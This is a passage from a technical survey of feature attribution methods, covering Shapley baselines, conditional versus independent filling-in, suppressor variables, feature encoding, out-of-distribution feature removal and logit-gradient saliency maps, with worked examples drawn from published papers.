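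Changing the baseline changes the comparison, and can change the scores even when the model and the applicant stay the same. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the applicant is compared with someone who has only the first warning sign. That person's output is also 1, so there is no difference to divide up, and both Shapley scores are 0. If the baseline is instead the average over a population in which each sign is present half the time, independently of the other, the average output is 0.75 and each sign scores 0.125.

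Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image, so that people can read the scores as dividing up the output itself. A credit model, however, may have no equivalent neutral applicant. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses using the average output over a whole population as the baseline, as SHAP usually does, which raises a problem that is hard to see with a single baseline.

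### True to the model or true to the data

Calculating Shapley values requires a model output for every subset of the features, but most models can't run with inputs missing. The program has to fill the gaps with values from other people's records. In independent filling-in, also called interventional, marginal or off-manifold, it draws those values from everyone, regardless of the applicant's known features. In conditional filling-in, also called observational or on-manifold, it draws them only from people who match the applicant on those features.

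Janzing and colleagues compare the two using a very simple model, f = x₁. The model ignores the second feature, x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both are 1 for the applicant.

| | Independent filling-in | Conditional filling-in |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Average output, only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
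| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for x₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score for x₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

The difference comes from the third row. In real data, x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1, so with conditional filling-in, knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals the output even though the model never uses x₂.

Janzing and colleagues consider a positive score for a feature the model ignores plainly wrong. They point out that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding facts in the world. They therefore argue that an input's effect should be measured as in an experiment, by setting that input and letting the others vary as they normally do. Independent filling-in does this. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional filling-in and used independent filling-in as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue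 that the approximation is the right method and that researchers who tried to improve it were making it worse.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposite side in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Their best argument is about models that make similar predictions for real people but use different formulas. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. With independent filling-in, the score for sex across the whole dataset was zero in the second version, but with conditional filling-in, the two versions had similar scores. An auditor who relied on the zero could conclude that the penalty had removed a bias, even though the predictions had hardly changed.

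In a second experiment, they generated records with 20 features that normally moved together, except that in 1% of records the first five moved the opposite way. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. Because they had constructed the outliers, they knew that a correct explanation of one should give the five highest scores to those five features. Independent filling-in failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling-in failed far less often. Independent filling-in mixed values from different records, and the mixtures looked like outliers themselves.

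They also showed that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional scores describe how well each feature predicts the outcome in the data, regardless of which model is used. To check this, they trained 1,024 models to predict LSD use, one for each possible combination of ten other drugs, and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results agreed with the conditional scores for a single model trained on all ten.

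Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that which approach is right depends on the application. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know about the lender's model, so the scores should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug has little interest in any one model, and wants scores that are true to the data.

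They tested the first case on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, with a simple model of default. For each applicant they ranked the features by score, then set them to the average one at a time and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling-in. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the independent score is exactly the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the model's raw score changes when the feature is set to the average.

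Chen and colleagues' gene experiment is more informative. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a type of model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to the ones the model had dropped. But a type of model that shares weight among correlated genes from the start spreads the credit even with independent filling-in. Choosing a different model can therefore provide some of the benefit of conditional scores.

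When x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, a model that uses only x₁, one that uses only x₂, and one that averages the two all fit equally well. Which one emerges from training depends on the model prior or the random seed. The scores of 0.5 and 0 are faithful to the trained function, but the data did not determine that split. The conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for all three models. They suit a reader who wants to know what the model learned from the data, but an auditor can't use them to find out which column the model reads.

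Conditional scores depend on which other features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model had no access to, to the explanation, it received a score and the other features' scores fell. They suggest this could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers left out.

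Conditional scores are also harder to compute, because the program has to estimate how the missing features vary given the known ones, for every possible group of known features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage compared with independent scores. Software therefore often fills in missing features independently. Sarpong and Commey write that the definition of v(S), which includes the choice between conditional and independent filling-in, is often "the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley attributions.

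### Features that cancel noise

Correlated features cause another problem, even when the model is as good as it can be. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is high for their age. Age then affects the prediction, although by itself it carries no information about the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another feature. The example comes from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024).

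The simplest version has a target z and some unrelated noise d. The model receives x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d. The best possible model is f = x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and recovers z exactly. If all these quantities average 0 and, in one case, z is 1 and d is 3, then x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3. With the average as the baseline, single removal, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with independent filling-in all give x₁ a score of +4 and x₂ a score of −3. On its own, x₂ carries no information about the target, but a reader would take its score as strong evidence against the outcome.

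Conditional filling-in reduces the problem without removing it. If z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the scores become about 0.88 and 0.12. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed a slightly more general version in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They found that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with either kind of filling-in all gave the suppressor a score other than 0. Ignoring low scores would not help, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. A few less common methods gave the suppressor 0, and all of them used the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

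*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how badly a person could misread such a score. A patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. The Shapley value for a large breakfast counts against diabetes, since the food already explains the high blood sugar. Someone who didn't know how the test works might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

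Scoring each feature by itself would give breakfast a 0, but Martin and Haufe reject this solution because some features are informative only in combination. For example, predicting whether two coin tosses match requires knowing both, since one toss alone doesn't help. Martin and Haufe propose using a causal diagram of how the features affect one another, which has to come from outside the data.

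Haufe and colleagues conclude that current attributions can't reliably serve most of the purposes people use them for. A doctor can't reject a model just because it highlights something unrelated to the disease, since the model may be right to use it. A high score for sex might mean that a model treats men and women differently without good reason, or that it uses sex to correct another feature for a difference between them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) even classes scores for suppressors as false positives.

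But the model does use x₂. Without it, the model could only guess z from a noisy measurement. Changing x₂ while leaving x₁ alone changes the output by the same amount, so a score of 0 would misdescribe the formula x₁ − x₂. x₂ is also informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 4, learning that d is 3 reveals that z is 1. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a related point about image classifiers that use a watermark only to cancel its effect on other pixels. Those models worked equally well on images without the watermark, so "correcting" them would have been unnecessary and could have made them less accurate. The scores alone could not distinguish these models from ones that had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of the answer.

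Haufe and colleagues respond that the example makes it unclear what "using a feature" means. When d changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits x₂ by itself. This is the same disagreement as the one over filling-in, except that here the training data did teach the model to subtract x₂. The score is faithful and reflects something learned from data. A reader goes wrong only by assuming, quite naturally, that an important feature must be related to the outcome. How often this matters is unknown. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in simulations of many methods, but describes its extent in practice as hard to estimate.

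### The effect of how features are encoded

Someone has to decide how to represent a fact such as a person's age before a model or an explanation program can use it, and that choice can change the feature's SHAP score. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a US census survey, in which age was the most important feature in one person's prediction, with a score of 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each exact age with the median of its band, without changing the model. Age's score fell to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

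They explain the effect with an imaginary loan applicant aged 30. If most applicants are older, an age of 30 is unusual, but "under 50" may still describe most of them and so hardly stand out.

Hwang and colleagues ran their larger tests on survey records of about 46,000 people in Virginia. Grouping age into five or ten bands moved it by as many as 20 places in some people's feature rankings. When age had been the top feature, it often fell three to five places. These figures overstate how much encoding changes the explanation itself, because the researchers trained a new model for each set of bands. A model that receives only rough ages has less to learn from age and may rely on it less, in which case the lower score would be accurate. They also showed that a company could keep the same model and search for an encoding that makes a protected feature look unimportant.

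Categories raise the same difficulty. Merging White people with Black people, or with Asian people, into one group could bring the score for race close to zero. Software also often splits a category into several yes-or-no columns, such as one for "smoker" and one for "non-smoker". Each of these columns determines the other, so, as with a copied feature, the credit may fall on either or both. Hwang and colleagues added up the scores for the race columns, but a chart that lists them separately could make race look less important than it is.

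### A method's own preferences

With text, some methods tend to give higher scores to certain positions or words regardless of the content. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training language models on data with no pattern to learn. They made sequences of 20 items, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave each sequence a random label. They trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on these labels, ten times each with different seeds. Then they recorded which item each of six attribution methods scored highest. If neither the models nor the methods were biased, the top item should have been in each position equally often.

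On the strings of full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured some positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, their distance from an even spread was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with only 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. In ModernBERT, however, Integrated Gradients favoured one punctuation mark over the other more strongly than plain gradients did. Across three such datasets and two models, plain gradients differed most from the other methods on position in five of six cases.

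Part of this must come from the methods, since they gave different results for the same models. The rest could come from the models, which may have learned biases in earlier training on ordinary text. A difference between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, because gradients and integrated gradients measure different things. Two standard tests of faithfulness did not detect the strong biases of plain gradients.

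Kamp and colleagues then used a task that the models could learn: recognising whether a text described causes and effects. Each text had three sentences of the same kind, which the researchers presented in all six orders. The position preferences were much weaker. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without a causal statement. The random strings are therefore closer to a worst case, and a method's preferences probably matter most when the model has little evidence to use.

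*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared methods on tasks with a known answer. The data came from rules that used five or six of 20 features, and the rest were noise. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the features matched the ranking implied by the rule, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Linear rule | Curved rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
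| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

LIME fits a weighted sum, so, as expected, it did nearly as well as the best method on the linear rule and worst on the other two. AGOP-IxG, which came first on all three, is Katakam's own method. It filters out directions in which the model's output rarely varies across the training data.

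For the curved rule and the one with interactions, the "right" ranking came from multiplying each feature by the gradient of the rule, so a method that accurately measures something else is marked down. The comparison also treats the rule, rather than the model, as the truth. On the task with interactions, SHAP gave about half of its total score to the noise features. The network had fitted its training data perfectly, including deliberate random errors in the labels, so it may have been responding to the noise. If it was, those scores described the model accurately, even though they were wrong about the data.

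## How removing a feature brings in behaviour not learned from data

Removing a feature to compute an attribution often produces an input unlike anything in the training data, as when credit use was left blank to compute the refused applicant's +0.17. Hase and colleagues argue in five steps that this is a general fault in standard attributions for neural networks.

1. A feature's score depends on how the output changes when something else takes the feature's place. The rule for what goes there is the replace function.
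2. The altered input is usually out-of-distribution, because it contains values that never occurred in training.
3. The data therefore did not determine the model's output for it.
4. The model prior, the random seed and other training settings largely determine that output instead.
5. People do not expect those things to shape a score.

They conclude that the scores are socially misaligned to the extent that the prior and the seed influence them.

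*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also argues that removing features can give the model unfamiliar inputs. When features are correlated, filling in the removed ones independently of the rest produces combinations that real records lack, such as a 19-year-old with forty years of credit history. The model has "not learned much about this part of the feature space". Even plain gradients, which involve only tiny changes, have this weakness when one column always copies another, because changing one column alone breaks the match.

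The training data determine some outputs more than others. If one word of a 30-word review is replaced, the review still resembles those in the training data, and the model's output probably depends mostly on what it learned from them. This is much less likely if 25 words are replaced. Shapley values and LIME both run the model on many inputs with half or more of the features missing.

In Hase and colleagues' causal diagram, an explanation depends on the input and the trained model, which in turn depends on the training data, the training algorithm, the model prior and the random seed. In practice nobody can completely separate the influence of the data from that of the prior and the seed. Every network starts with a prior and initial weights, which affect its outputs for ordinary inputs as well as for inputs with features removed, but only for ordinary inputs are there training data to counteract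 that effect.

### A classifier of single words

Hase and colleagues illustrate the argument with a version of BERT trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. The replace function substitutes a MASK token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Each input is only one word, so the altered input is always just MASK, and a word's importance is the output for that word minus the output for MASK. But MASK is not in the dictionary, so the classifier was not trained to give any particular sentiment output for it.

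Suppose two developers train this classifier on the same dictionary with different seeds, and the resulting classifiers, A and B, give the same output for every word in the dictionary and differ only on MASK.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that "good" is positive | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability that MASK is positive | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Importance of "good"** | **0.45** | **0.05** |
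| Probability that "dreadful" is negative | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability that MASK is negative | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Importance of "dreadful"** | **0.40** | **0.80** |

The two classifiers treat both words identically, but a reader would think that A relies on both about equally, and that B relies heavily on "dreadful" and hardly at all on "good".

BERT is an imperfect example because MASK appeared in its earlier training, when it learned to guess hidden words in ordinary text. Hase and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution if it does not come from the data used in the final round of training for the task. The earlier training may have influenced the output for MASK, but it didn't teach BERT whether MASK was positive or negative.

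Hase and colleagues did not measure how much models trained from real seeds would differ in their treatment of MASK. They trained ten models with different seeds for each condition, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports how much a given word's score varied among the ten. Their margins of error combine the variation between seeds with the variation between texts. They leave the effect of seeds and priors on explanations to future work. Kamp and colleagues list the seed as a possible source of the position and word preferences they found.

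### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

Researchers had doubts about removing features before this argument was made. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues trained an image classifier that was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new models trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently contained most of the information a classifier needs, so most of the original model's drop in accuracy came from the altered images being unlike those it was trained on.

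Hooker and colleagues concluded that when a model does worse after features are removed, nobody can tell without retraining whether it has lost information or whether the input now comes from a different distribution than the training data. ROAR, their test of attribution methods, therefore retrains the model after removing features.

Hase and colleagues reject this argument when the aim is to explain one trained model. Only the input changed, so the replacement caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model from the one being explained.

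An experiment by Hooker and colleagues supports this reply. They generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the target, and removed the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly unless they retrained it, and they took this as evidence that the test without retraining was misleading. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model would normally use the 12 to cancel noise in the other four, like the suppressor variables described earlier. The original model probably did rely on them, and the retrained models learned to do without them. Retraining therefore shows which features contain information that some model could use, rather than which features the original model uses.

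Part of the older worry still applies to a single model, because replacing a feature also adds something to the input. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled as containing a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The black patches must have acted as evidence themselves, so scores based on such outputs could credit the irrelevant areas.

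Sridhar and colleagues measure this effect, called missingness bias, by how much removing random features changes the frequency of each predicted class. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels skewed predictions towards unrelated classes and made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

The bias could come from data rather than from the seed or the prior. Some brain scans already contain black areas, which a model could have learned to associate with healthy patients. Sridhar and colleagues also greatly reduced the bias with a linear correction to the model's final outputs, which suggests that much of it is a consistent shift towards certain classes.

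The results for tables are relevant to lenders, many of which use tree models. XGBoost, a popular program for building these models, has a built-in way of handling missing values. On two of the three medical tables, this method produced more bias than filling the gaps with averages, so a model that accepts missing values does not necessarily treat them as neutral.

### If the score describes the model correctly

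The reply to Hooker and colleagues also creates a problem for Hase and colleagues. If the reason the output changed is not in doubt, then the importance of 0.05 for "good" correctly describes classifier B. The classifier does output 0.90 for MASK, and that is as much a fact about the trained function as its output for any real word.

The best support for this objection comes from Janzing and colleagues, who point out that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever is true of the real object those inputs describe. What the program would return for a given input is therefore a legitimate causal question, even if no such object exists. For example, a lender can ask what its model returns when a field is blank, even if no actual borrower has a blank there.

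Hase and colleagues can accept all of this, because they claim only that people misread the scores, not that the scores are false. The objection therefore doesn't affect the first four steps of their argument. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the last step, the stipulated expectation, which has the least evidence behind it.

The problem matters whatever people expect of attributions, because classifiers A and B give the same output for every word in the dictionary, yet "good" has nine times the importance in one that it has in the other. The difference reflects only how they behave in a situation that never arises in use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same criticism of Shapley values with independent filling-in, which can change when the model's behaviour changes only outside the data distribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations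 as feature importance measures* describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this deliberately, by manipulating a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to control the explanations for familiar ones.

Sometimes the unfamiliar inputs do occur in practice. If a credit bureau's system fails and the lender's model receives blanks, the lender needs to know how the model will handle them, whether or not it learned that behaviour from data. In that case, the lender wants an attribution score based on the blanks. Chen and colleagues similarly said that the right way to fill in missing features depends on the application.

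Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make the requirement part of the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which presents a text generator from Guide Labs. They define a word's score as the change in output when a baseline replaces the word, and call the score meaningful only if the altered input is in-distribution. A faithful attribution, for them, must correctly predict the effect of changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind the model trained on. By this definition the scores from classifiers A and B are unfaithful, whereas Hase and colleagues would call them socially misaligned. The two groups agree on the facts and on what is wrong with such scores, and differ here only over which term to use.

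### Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness

Researchers also remove features to judge how good an explanation is. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two measures that became standard. Let x be the text, e the words that the explanation selects, and f(x) the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text. Then:

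Sufficiency = f(x) − f(only e)

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

A good explanation has low Sufficiency, meaning the model stays almost as confident when given only the selected words, and high Comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence when those words are removed. Suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that "a good film" is positive, and the explanation selects "good". If the classifier is 0.93 confident given only "good", Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. If it is 0.55 confident without "good", Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40.

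For attribution scores, DeYoung and colleagues selected the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. Hase and colleagues averaged over 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, so they had to remove between 50% and 95% of each text to compute Sufficiency.

Both measures have the same fault as the scores. In the single-word classifiers, the only possible explanation for "good" is the word itself. That explanation is equally correct for both classifiers, but its Comprehensiveness is 0.45 for classifier A and 0.05 for classifier B. A low figure could mean that a method picked the wrong words, or only that the model is confident about texts with words removed.

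The fault is probably less serious when researchers compare two methods on the same model, since the model's quirks affect both. It doesn't disappear, because the methods remove different words and so produce different altered texts. Methods that themselves remove words, such as LIME, also have an advantage, because that is nearly what the Comprehensiveness measure does. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues reported a Comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.058 for random words.

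To test how much the measures depend on unfamiliar inputs, Hase and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained on texts with random words missing. For each text, they tried many random selections of words and kept the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best selections had an average Comprehensiveness of 55.78 percentage points for ordinary models and 31.62 for those trained on incomplete texts. On SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are related, Sufficiency worsened from −1.54 to 15.38 with this training, but it changed little on the other datasets.

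They suggest that when altered texts are out-of-distribution, it is easier to find a selection of words that pushes the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. This can make an ordinary model seem easier to explain merely because it was not trained on such texts. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the random seed or the prior, because training on incomplete texts may itself make a model's confidence fall less when words are missing.

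People can also manipulate the measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the Comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 on one dataset, while the classifier's accuracy score stayed the same.

### Five ways to remove a word

Some replacements for removed features may produce inputs closer to a model's training data than others. Hase and colleagues compared five replace functions on BERT and the related RoBERTa. They trained ten of each model, with different seeds, on SNLI and on SST-2 (the film review sentences). They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured how far accuracy fell.

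| Replace function | What the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, with a setting that stops the network from using the removed tokens | One of the two best |
| MASK token | A placeholder for each removed token | One of the two best |
| Slice out | A shorter text, without the removed tokens | Up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of each removed token's numerical code | Up to 10.45 points worse than MASK (BERT, SST-2) |
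| Marginalize | Several versions with plausible tokens filled in by another language model, whose predictions are combined | Often more than 10 points worse than the best |

Hase and colleagues recommend using the attention mask or the MASK token to remove features from models with ordinary training. They recommend these only relative to other methods, since their example of what can go wrong also uses the MASK token.

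Marginalizing did surprisingly poorly, given that its texts should look the most natural, but the test's design may explain the result. For each of the other four functions, the test used ten altered versions of each text, with different tokens missing, and took the majority prediction. It used only one version for marginalizing, because that function was so slow. With 80% of the tokens missing, any given token has about an 89% chance of appearing in at least one of ten versions. The other functions therefore had far more information, and the comparison is weak evidence about marginalizing.

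Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of how familiar the inputs are, because it falls when useful words disappear, however natural the replacement. The four functions that had ten versions all removed the same amount of text, so the differences between them must come mainly from the replacement. But a model's confidence can change a lot when a text is altered, even if its answer stays correct, and attribution scores use the confidence. A replace function that preserves accuracy could therefore still leave the scores dependent on the seed.

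### Models that generate text

BERT was at least trained on texts with hidden words, whereas most language models that generate text, called autoregressive models, were trained only to predict the next token from the ones before it. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested how this affects removing features, using two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They had trained one version further on the classification task and used the other, the general instruction-following version, as it was.

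They altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in SST-2 sentences, starting with those that an attribution method ranked highest. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if its likelihood under the model was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

| Replacement | Instruction-following version | Version trained on the task |
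|---|---|---|
| Placeholder for an unknown word | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Placeholder for a masked word | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Attention mask | 63–81% | 0% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |

How well a replacement works can depend on the kind of model. The attention mask and the MASK token did best with BERT, but they produced mostly out-of-distribution sentences for the instruction-following model.

Despite the low figures for the other version, its inputs are still out-of-distribution by Hase and colleagues' definition, because its training on the task didn't include placeholders either. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that further training on a task makes models less sensitive to odd style. Their measure therefore reflects a model's sensitivity to unusual text, which can be low even for kinds of input that were absent from its training.

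The choice of replacement also affected which attribution methods looked best. The rankings of methods were similar across replacements for the version trained on the task, but for the instruction-following version, the rankings from deletion, placeholders and attention masks agreed poorly. Rankings agreed well only when another language model filled the gaps with fluent text meant to change the answer. Gemma-2b is small by current standards, and larger models may be less affected by damaged text.

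Researchers have no agreed way to remove text from a prompt. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces important tokens with whitespace, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) removes text with the attention mask. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that deleting tokens can shift the distribution, and that many programs therefore substitute a baseline. But a baseline can be just as unfamiliar to the model. Results from these tests are hard to compare, since a method could do well with one replacement and badly with another.

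A classifier has one output to explain, but a text generator produces many tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Anyone explaining generated text therefore also has to decide whether to explain one token or the whole answer, and whether to treat the model's own earlier words as features or hold them fixed. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a faithfulness test has to change the features the explanation covers and measure the same output it explains.

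A text generator can also make up for missing evidence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness to generated sentences, and finds that removing important evidence has a limited effect because models can write plausible text from memory. For example, if someone deletes the sentence about a person's birthplace from a short biography in the prompt, the model may still name the right town. The deleted sentence then gets a low score, even if the model used it when it was there. The model's behaviour after the removal does come from training data in this case, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the sentence.

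## How initial weights and training settings affect saliency maps

The single-word classifiers A and B differed only on MASK. Two classifiers can get different attributions even when they give identical probabilities for every possible input, because many methods use numbers that a network calculates just before the probabilities.

These numbers are called logits. A classifier calculates one for each class, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

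pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the logit for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Researchers often take the gradient of the predicted class's logit instead of its probability. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that the gradient of a logit can be changed to almost anything without changing the probabilities. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images drawn as heat maps over the pixels.

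### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding any one function g(x) of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input. Each exponential becomes exp(fᵢ + g) = exp(fᵢ) × exp(g), so the factor exp(g) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. But the gradient of the logit for class i changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and ∇g can point in any direction.

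A classifier with two features and two classes is enough to show the effect. The altered version below adds 10x₂ to both logits.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for class 1 | 2x₁ | 2x₁ + 10x₂ |
| Logit for class 2 | 0 | 10x₂ |
| Probability of class 1 | 1 / (1 + exp(−2x₁)) | 1 / (1 + exp(−2x₁)) |
| **Gradient of the logit for class 1** | **(2, 0)** | **(2, 10)** |

The second feature doesn't affect either classifier's probabilities, but its gradient in the altered classifier is five times that of the feature that alone determines them.

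Training does not correct this, because a classifier's loss normally depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the added function g is always zero. The data can still affect g indirectly, since the logits share weights and each update to those weights changes all the logits. But a misleading g adds no error on any training image, so g can depend heavily on the initial weights, the architecture and settings such as a penalty on large weights.

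Lerma and Lucas demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photographs. They used Grad-CAM, which takes the patterns detected in one of the network's last layers and weights each by how strongly the class's logit depends on it, to produce a coarse map of the regions that matter. They then added the same quantity to every logit, ten times the total activity of the units for the top left corner of the picture. Grad-CAM now highlighted the top left corner whether the class was football or maze, while the maps calculated from probabilities did not change.

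Someone could tamper with a published model in this way, and users would struggle to notice because its answers wouldn't change. Lerma and Lucas think a similar distortion could conceivably arise by accident in ordinary training, but they constructed their example deliberately, and it doesn't show how often that happens.

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change attributions computed from the probability, its logarithm, or the difference between two logits, because g cancels. In a credit model with a single risk output, adding g would change the probabilities because there is no second logit to shift by the same amount. Integrated Gradients and methods that remove features are affected if they use a single logit. Replacing x with x′ then adds g(x) − g(x′) to any real effect. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical scores for networks that compute the same function,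 but this doesn't rule out the problem because "the function" could mean either the logits or the probabilities.

Using probabilities has other problems. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a small, rapid oscillation, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as m × ε. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10. Unlike the logit shift, the oscillation does alter the output slightly. The gradient of the loss is also close to zero when a classifier is very confident, so noise left over from training can easily exceed it.

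### Why gradients usually look sensible

If training leaves g free, it is puzzling that logit gradients for photographs tend to highlight the pixels people consider important. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also model what the images look like.

Suppose exp(fᵢ(x)) is proportional to the probability density of getting image x together with class i. Dividing it by the sum over all classes then gives the probability of class i for that image, which is the softmax formula. We can therefore read any softmax classifier as containing a density model, even if its developers never intended one. On this reading, the gradient of fᵢ shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of class i. Adding g changes the density the model assigns to the image, but not the class probabilities.

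Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that gradients look sensible when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. They tested this with four 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the first network normally. For the second they added score matching, which pushes the gradients of a model's log-density towards those of the data, and for the third they pushed in the opposite direction. For the fourth they added a simple penalty on large gradients.

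The test of the density models started from random inputs and adjusted the pixels to raise the logit of a chosen class. It then checked whether a separately trained classifier assigned the resulting image to that class.

| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Against score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
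| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's average colour and measured accuracy again. If the gradients are a good guide to which pixels matter, replacing these should lower accuracy only slightly. As the hypothesis predicts, the networks with score matching and the gradient penalty did best, and the one trained against score matching did worst.

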